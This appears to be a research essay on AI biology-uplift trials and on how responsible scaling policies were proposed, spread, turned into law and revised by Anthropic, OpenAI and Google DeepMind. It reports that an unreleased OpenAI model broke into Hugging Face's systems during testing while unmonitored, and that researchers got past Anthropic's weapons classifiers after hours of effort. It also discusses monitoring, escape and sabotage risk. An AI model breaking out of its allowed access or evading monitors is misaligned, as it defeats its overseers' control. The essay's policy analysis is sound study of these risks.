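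Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit from AI. On one basic task, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them.

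*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the same month, used on-screen tests and reported very different results. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices without it. However, one cohort had just ten people, and the benchmarks left out the manual work that most of Hong's participants failed to complete.

Experts may gain more than novices. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, although no plan was fully viable. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and the original claim was about non-experts.

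### Results that arrive late

By the time all these trials were published, developers had begun to replace the models tested. OpenAI published its results seven months after the version of GPT-4 it had tested. Hong's paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that the model roughly doubled experts' scores on a virology task. Hong's trial included o3, and a week before it began, OpenAI said it expected some of o3's successors to reach its high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst the newest models could do.

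Six days after their paper appeared, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial with ambiguous results, and that stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It did not name the trial, but the description fits this one, which received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded. Anthropic said its models now passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company also used this ambiguity to justify revising its safety policy.

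### Whether a poorly supported claim can still be right

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period between July 2025 and July 2026. In trials from that period, AI significantly helped experts with written tasks and may have helped novices slightly in the laboratory. No trial found that AI could fill in all the missing pieces, and none tested a complete attack, which would be unethical. The forecast looks more plausible than it did when RAND and OpenAI published their studies in 2024, but the trials have not confirmed it.

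The students in Soice's 2023 classroom exercise would probably have reported much the same things whether or not chatbots were better than search engines, so the exercise was very weak evidence either way. That would remain true even if later models proved dangerous. The better argument in 2023 was that models were improving quickly and might soon be able to tutor people in laboratory work. Policymakers could have adopted that argument as a judgement about the future, without treating the exercise as proof.

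How much the weak evidence matters depends on how governments and companies used it. Asking developers to test their models and report the results is a sensible response to a serious danger that nobody has measured, and some of the later tests came from companies that did this. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution while still unsure whether its models had reached the capability threshold that required them. It could later adjust these safeguards. Government restrictions on open-weight models would burden everyone who uses them for research or business, and neither the 2023 studies nor later trials have shown how much the restrictions would reduce the risk of an attack.

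## How responsible scaling policies were proposed and spread

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a responsible scaling policy, under which it later activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, did not publish its full explanation of the idea until a week later, in the post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), though it had already been consulting several parties about it. METR noted that a California state senator, the British technology secretary and Anthropic had all discussed responsible scaling in public.

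### What METR proposed

A responsible scaling policy, as METR defined it, specifies how capable a model a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies when it would be too dangerous to go on releasing models or making them more capable. METR wanted every policy to cover five components:

- limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe;
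- protections: which current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs in time;
- response: whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the safeguards cannot catch up quickly;
- accountability: how outsiders can check that the company keeps its promises, and how it avoids rushed or secretive changes to the policy.

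The limits and protections combine into if-then commitments. METR's main example was biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail, the company would have to ensure that nobody, inside or outside the company, could get that help from the model, and that its security was good enough to prevent theft of the weights.

A company that could not prevent misuse would have to stop anyone, including its own staff, from using the model. A company that could not prevent theft would have to protect the existing weights as well as it could and stop developing more models with that capability until its security improved. A company that could prevent both could continue, and its customers would keep the medical benefits that probably come with the same capability.

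METR's second example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. METR suggested that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely if a model had still more extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction.

Unlike a compute threshold, an if-then commitment depends on a capability evaluation, so it fails if the evaluation misses the capability.

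### The caveats, and one that METR reworded

METR claimed that widespread adoption of good responsible scaling policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual. It had no practical evidence for this, since the only existing policy was a week old. METR based its case on incentives and attached several warnings to it.

METR wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". It called the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risks very new, and said nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

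METR also warned that the policies could increase risk if cautious companies slowed down while reckless ones pressed ahead. It therefore proposed an escape clause. A company could continue scaling if it thought the danger from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

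METR edited its warning about voluntary commitments on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because readers feared that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. The present wording was therefore public when companies adopted policies from November onwards, but not when Anthropic adopted its policy in September. The misunderstanding was foreseeable, since readers raised the concern within a month.

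### The argument of October 2023

Most of the public dispute took place in the two weeks before the Bletchley summit. An index on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, lists seven posts on the subject from 14 to 29 October. Supporters and critics both took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they disagreed about whether a promise to stop later would help or hinder the campaign to stop now.

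Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to build that condition into their policies. He also argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict rules that applied only to later, more powerful models. Once 80 percent of companies had made such promises, he argued, governments would have an obvious way to deal with the other 20 percent.

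Hubinger acknowledged a gap in this plan. He thought careful testers could already measure whether a model could do something dangerous, but that nobody could reliably measure whether it would try. He wanted policies to explicitly leave room for tests of whether a model would try, which researchers would add once they understood the inner workings of models. Until then, the rules would block companies from scaling past the point where models might be able to take over.

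Commenters under *RSPs are pauses done right* doubted even the first kind of test. One wrote that evaluators can find only what current methods bring out of a model, while someone misusing it later may have better methods. Another rejected the claim that pause campaigners had no concrete policy, pointing to the Future of Life Institute's letter.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a more political case. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he was unsure about a partial pause, which might cover only some countries or last only until the next election. He argued that conditional pauses could win over people who thought the dangers were remote, as well as those who mainly wanted the United States to stay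 ahead. People could agree that certain test results would justify a pause and still think that other things would justify one too.

Karnofsky agreed that the policies might lead governments to do nothing more, or simply to copy them into law. He thought this risk was fairly low, because a public that wanted strict rules would treat the companies' promises as a minimum. He offered no historical cases to support this prediction.

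Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea's content, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. One reader found this implausible, since a pause of a few years would hardly make so much difference if AI was very hard to control. Christiano replied that the estimate assumed international regulation and, if necessary, a much longer pause. It is therefore weak evidence of how much the voluntary policies that companies actually adopted would reduce the risk. Christiano also had doubts about the name, because people could reasonably object that a company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not acting responsibly.

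The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards for about ten months. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos compared METR's components for these policies with a general international standard for managing risk. The main complaint was that the policies never stated how much risk was acceptable. US regulators require that a nuclear reactor's design keep the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI company, by contrast, might set its limit at a model that lets most people with a life-sciences degree make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether a model that let only 10 percent of them do so would be acceptable, and argued that nobody can answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

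This is a good objection to how the companies justified their limits, but a numerical threshold would have been hard to apply. As Campos acknowledged, engineers can calculate the odds of a reactor failing because they understand how reactors fail, and nobody understood language models that well. The alternative was to ask a panel of independent forecasters. Campos had informally asked some to estimate the annual extinction risk from a model at Anthropic's third safety level (ASL-3), and their estimates were several times above 1 percent and up to 5 percent. Anthropic has operated models under ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but a year and a half is too short to refute estimates of that size.

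Campos also thought that METR's escape clause would destroy the commitments, because every company believes it is one of the good ones and could conclude that the world would be safer if it carried on. He preferred the narrower version in Anthropic's policy and objected to METR offering the broad one to the whole industry.

Habryka and Greenblatt's dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) raised the worry that supporters were defending an ideal policy when the only real one was Anthropic's. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, assessed Anthropic's policy against British government guidance and, like Campos, recommended risk thresholds that others could verify.

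Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a long post on the policies that December, reviewed OpenAI's version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023). He argued that outsiders will get more out of a released model than its developer demonstrated in testing, so a company has to allow for this when it sets its thresholds. The safety buffer for compute thresholds is based on the same reasoning.

### Whether a pause was ever the point

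Defenders of responsible scaling policies disagreed about what the policies were for. Hubinger presented them as the best route to a pause. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. In his account, the three goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

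In its text, METR asked whether a company was prepared to pause, but also described a way out if competitors did not pause. A careful reader in 2023 could have seen that the promise was conditional, but a legislator who heard only that companies would stop at dangerous capabilities would probably have understood a much firmer commitment.

Karnofsky now thinks METR's escape clause relied too heavily on evaluations. METR had imagined a company announcing that its models posed an immediate danger, but in practice the evidence may be as ambiguous as the results of the biology trials. A company in that position has little alarming evidence to bring to a government, and METR's proposal gave it no clear instructions.

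An early-2025 reviewer, commenting beneath Hubinger's essay, similarly thought that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced through international regulation might be. The reviewer also saw no likely way to get 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies soon. Hubinger replied that government action was already the second step in his story. The body of the essay supports this, but its title doesn't reflect it.

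### From one company to twelve

METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's policy to governments at the Bletchley summit on 1 November, and the company published his speech as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British government had just issued its own guidance under the name "responsible capability scaling".

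OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023, 83 days after METR's post, with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it if that rating was high or lower. Mowshowitz liked the separate limits. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, the framework also set up a dedicated team and an advisory group to oversee safety decisions.

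Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework named "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and the company aimed to have it working by early 2025. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In eight months, METR's if-then commitment had become an international pledge, with signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

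Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to adopt a framework and that 11 others had followed by early 2026. By that count, at least four of the 16 original Seoul signatories still had not published the framework they promised a year after the deadline.

The rapid spread of these policies is easier to explain by the terms companies were accepting than by evidence that the policies worked. When OpenAI adopted its framework, Anthropic's was only 90 days old and its stricter levels were untested. As Hubinger had predicted, companies found it easy to accept conditions that would apply only to future models. The summits also gave them deadlines for having something to show.

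The best evidence that a policy changed a company's behaviour came later, from Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the revision of its policy. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain dangerous requests without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure about the effect on security, where the policy may have drawn effort away from ordinary improvements, and he doubts whether the gain in resistance was worth all the effort. He is not a neutral witness, but these doubts make his positive claim more believable.

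### From promises to law

Legislators took up the part of the idea that was easiest to require, a written safety framework. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish one. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks signatories to write one and submit it to the AI Office. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both laws and the code.

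Under California's law, a company chooses its own capability limits and safeguards but must follow the framework it publishes. It can still weaken its commitments, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law thus gives legal force to METR's fifth component, accountability, and leaves most of the other four to the developer.

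The European code is closer to the original if-then structure. Signatories must set criteria for how much systemic risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if it meets those criteria. This partly answers Campos, though signatories still propose their own criteria. Whether the criteria are strict enough depends on the AI Office.

METR and Hubinger were therefore right that voluntary policies could lead to regulation, which happened within two years. The readers who worried that voluntary policies would replace stricter regulation were also partly right, since both state laws require much less than METR's ideal policy. It is impossible to tell whether stricter laws would have passed without the companies' promises. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, when several leading companies already had frameworks, but Governor Newsom did not mention those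 frameworks in his stated reasons for vetoing it.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR expected companies to revise their policies as they learned. The main revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind went in both directions.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Some safeguards may depend on what other companies do | Recommended security levels for each critical capability; a first approach to deceptive models |
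| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor clause; persuasion dropped; autonomous replication moved to a lower tier | AI self-improvement gets its own thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | | New level for harmful manipulation; safety reviews extended to some internal uses |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | | Monitoring and security requirements during training |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | | Safety cases, with reviews before staff use and before release |

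The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced the four risk levels to two. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger and needs strong safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI had specified those safeguards, its policy was to "halt further development".

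OpenAI also set five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely, one of which is that the company can measure the risk. This makes the policy more practical, but a serious danger can get lower priority because nobody has a good test for it. In this version, OpenAI made autonomous replication, METR's second example from 2023, a research category, saying the threats it posed were not yet well enough understood. AI self-improvement, by contrast, got unusually concrete limits. One sign of Critical capability would be AI producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

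The new clause on competitors most clearly loosened the policy. If another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the competitor's.

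These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards silently. But METR wanted companies to admit that their own scaling was unsafe if they used their escape clauses, whereas OpenAI would argue that its model added little to an existing danger. Williams and Freund, writing about Anthropic's similar clause, point out that this gives a company an incentive to find the added risk small even when it is not. If several companies reason this way in turn, each can lower its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's without breaking its policy.

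Google DeepMind had made a comparable change two months earlier. In its February 2025 framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind specified fewer conditions than OpenAI. Anthropic had broadened its escape clause in October 2024, so within 18 months of Campos's post all three companies had reserved the right to apply weaker safeguards if their competitors did.

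Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause would give other companies an excuse to weaken theirs. OpenAI's later changes have mostly strengthened its commitments, following two alarming events that summer. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra.

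OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It had introduced stricter isolation for risky work, and automated monitors now checked a model's internal activity at every token. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release.

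A capability threshold had now slowed a leading developer and increased its computing needs. OpenAI said the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) called this "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because OpenAI did not monitor all its computing in this way.

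It is less clear that OpenAI followed its framework, which required it to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued under the new security requirements. The framework was meant to settle such questions in advance, but OpenAI could still argue that the model only might be Critical, or that the new requirements were the missing safeguards.

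The Hugging Face breach showed a different weakness, which is that an if-then commitment cannot trigger safeguards for a capability the company has failed to notice. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. There were also doubts about who at OpenAI was checking for such capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denied.

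In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires one review before its own staff can use a research model and another before release. Missing evidence counts against a model in a safety case, whereas under a plain capability threshold a model goes ahead unless tests flag it. This is close to the burden of proof that Campos wanted in 2023. Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached a critical capability level, and in September 2025 it had extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

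## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, 29 months after publishing the first responsible scaling policy, Anthropic removed its best-known commitment, which was to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Since version 3.0 of the policy, it has promised to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

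Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter handling rules for more dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 but promised to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

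Each level required both limits on what users could get from a model and protection of its weights against theft. Anthropic wrote in bold type that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet these requirements. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's guidance, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

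The policy had a narrow exception. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In a footnote, however, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' models as part of the existing danger when judging how much danger a model added, because doing so could start a race to the bottom.

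A reader in 2023 could therefore reasonably conclude that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. But Anthropic also set out a formal process for changing the document and said it would update it periodically, so readers could see that the promise might not last.

### Changes in 2024 and 2025

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

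The same version widened the escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Previously, the other developer had to be a bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

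Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that does AI research, since such a model could speed up progress until testing no longer kept pace. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic turned the old threshold for self-copying into a checkpoint that only triggered more testing, because it had decided its original ability level did not call for ASL-3.

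Anthropic's review of the policy's first year had already given a sign that the tests could not do what the policy required. Anthropic listed several small breaches, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. The new version of the policy dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

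In version 2.1, published on 31 March 2025, Anthropic split the AI research threshold into two, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes. It also withdrew its promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The original promise was meant to ensure that the rules were ready before the models that needed them, and the replacement does this less reliably.

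Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It changed one footnote, which defined the thieves that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of a few skilled employees. The argument is sensible, but the change removed one of the standard's hardest requirements just before Anthropic declared that it met the standard. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with the "public commitment" of the year before.

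### Version 3.0 and its successors

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

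Two promises to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will stop delaying if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will also delay as needed to match their safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, so these promises may seldom require it to delay.

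Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the old rule, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are not hard commitments. If Anthropic finds in a Risk Report that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain the comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors,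 must approve the report. This procedure is much more open than quietly lowering safeguards, but it formally allows an argument that Anthropic rejected in 2023, when it refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

Anthropic also changed what it meant by catastrophe. In 2023 its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The examples in version 3.0 are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic addresses the lower thresholds set by laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without explanation. The July 2026 version still had no threshold for cyberattacks. A month later, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out critical cyber capability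 in its upcoming model.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover. This statement gives no conditions, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

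Some later changes tightened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. However, one July change reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

The AI research threshold changed the most. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both earlier thresholds with a single one, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July the threshold would be crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and the doubling seemed likely to lead to still faster progress.

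Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and need a third as much of it for a given result, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. Anthropic adds that a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. A company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

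| Version | Promise to pause | Security of the weights | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency | ASL-3: theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | ASL-3: protection against non-state attackers | Automates an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speeds up progress |
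| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | ASL-3, without protection against sophisticated insiders | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only with a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | ASL-3 kept; protection against states recommended to the industry | Two years of progress in one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Unchanged | Replaces the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |

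### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic said in its announcement of version 3.0 that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. For biological weapons, its tests and the laboratory trial it had supported could not show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence persuades few people.

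The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

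Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping the rule, because since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. Uncertainty became a serious problem only because the next safeguards were so demanding that applying them as a precaution could mean stopping for years.

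The third reason is also awkward for Anthropic, because it wrote the pause commitment for situations in which it could build a model but not protect it. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would leave AI development to the developers with the weakest protections, and that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but the same argument could have been made in 2023, and METR's proposal that September discussed it. What changed after that was how soon Anthropic expected the rule to apply.

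The timing of the revision supports this reading, since Anthropic dropped the obligation just as it was about to become hard to avoid. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with the duty to write a formal case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had still done work of this kind, publishing a report on 10 February on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

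### Karnofsky on what the rule did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on politics than the company does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, three months before version 2.2 repeated the public commitment. Someone central to the policy was therefore arguing against its main promise while the company continued to advertise it, although one employee's proposal is not a company decision.

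Karnofsky's main complaint is about the thresholds for advanced weapons help and for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Staff generally understood that a model past either threshold would need protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that much security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions that would slow the company about as much.

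A finding that a model had crossed the capability threshold could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky expected it to bring little public benefit. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

This testimony is credible because it does not flatter his employer, but it could equally support giving the decision to somebody else. An outside evaluator with no stake in the company would not feel the same pressure, so the rule could have stayed. Karnofsky considered outside review promising but risky, because few organisations had the expertise and independence, and Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only if a report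 covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

He credits the old policy with the ASL-3 safeguards. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build these into every product, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints about harmless requests they blocked, and make sure partner companies ran them too. A useful side effect of the public report on these safeguards was that when someone proposed weakening a filter, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

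The security work had more mixed results. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy files as large as a model's weights. Employees disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop trusted colleagues from stealing the weights. Karnofsky thinks that requirement would have been unrealistic in the time available, but that the standard was not very ambitious without it.

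Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are difficult but achievable. He and METR had instead worked out what would make the risk low and made that a requirement. He had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and could easily revise a first draft. Anthropic did not object, and in version 2.0 it described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

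Oliver Habryka, who had debated the policies in public in 2023, disputes that even ASL-3 was a success. In a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that anyone could get past the safeguards of essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. Other commenters replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's filters did not yet cover. The researchers behind the example added that they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. These figures suggest that the filters are an obstacle for novices but a much smaller one for skilled attackers, though repeated attempts may also attract the company's attention.

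### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and says the company is responsible for this, but he points out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Habryka says that employees gave people this impression directly. He writes that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights against state-backed hackers. He had told them that such security was unachievable. He says the assurances also influenced people outside the company, including some who favoured racing China on the assumption that China could not steal the result.

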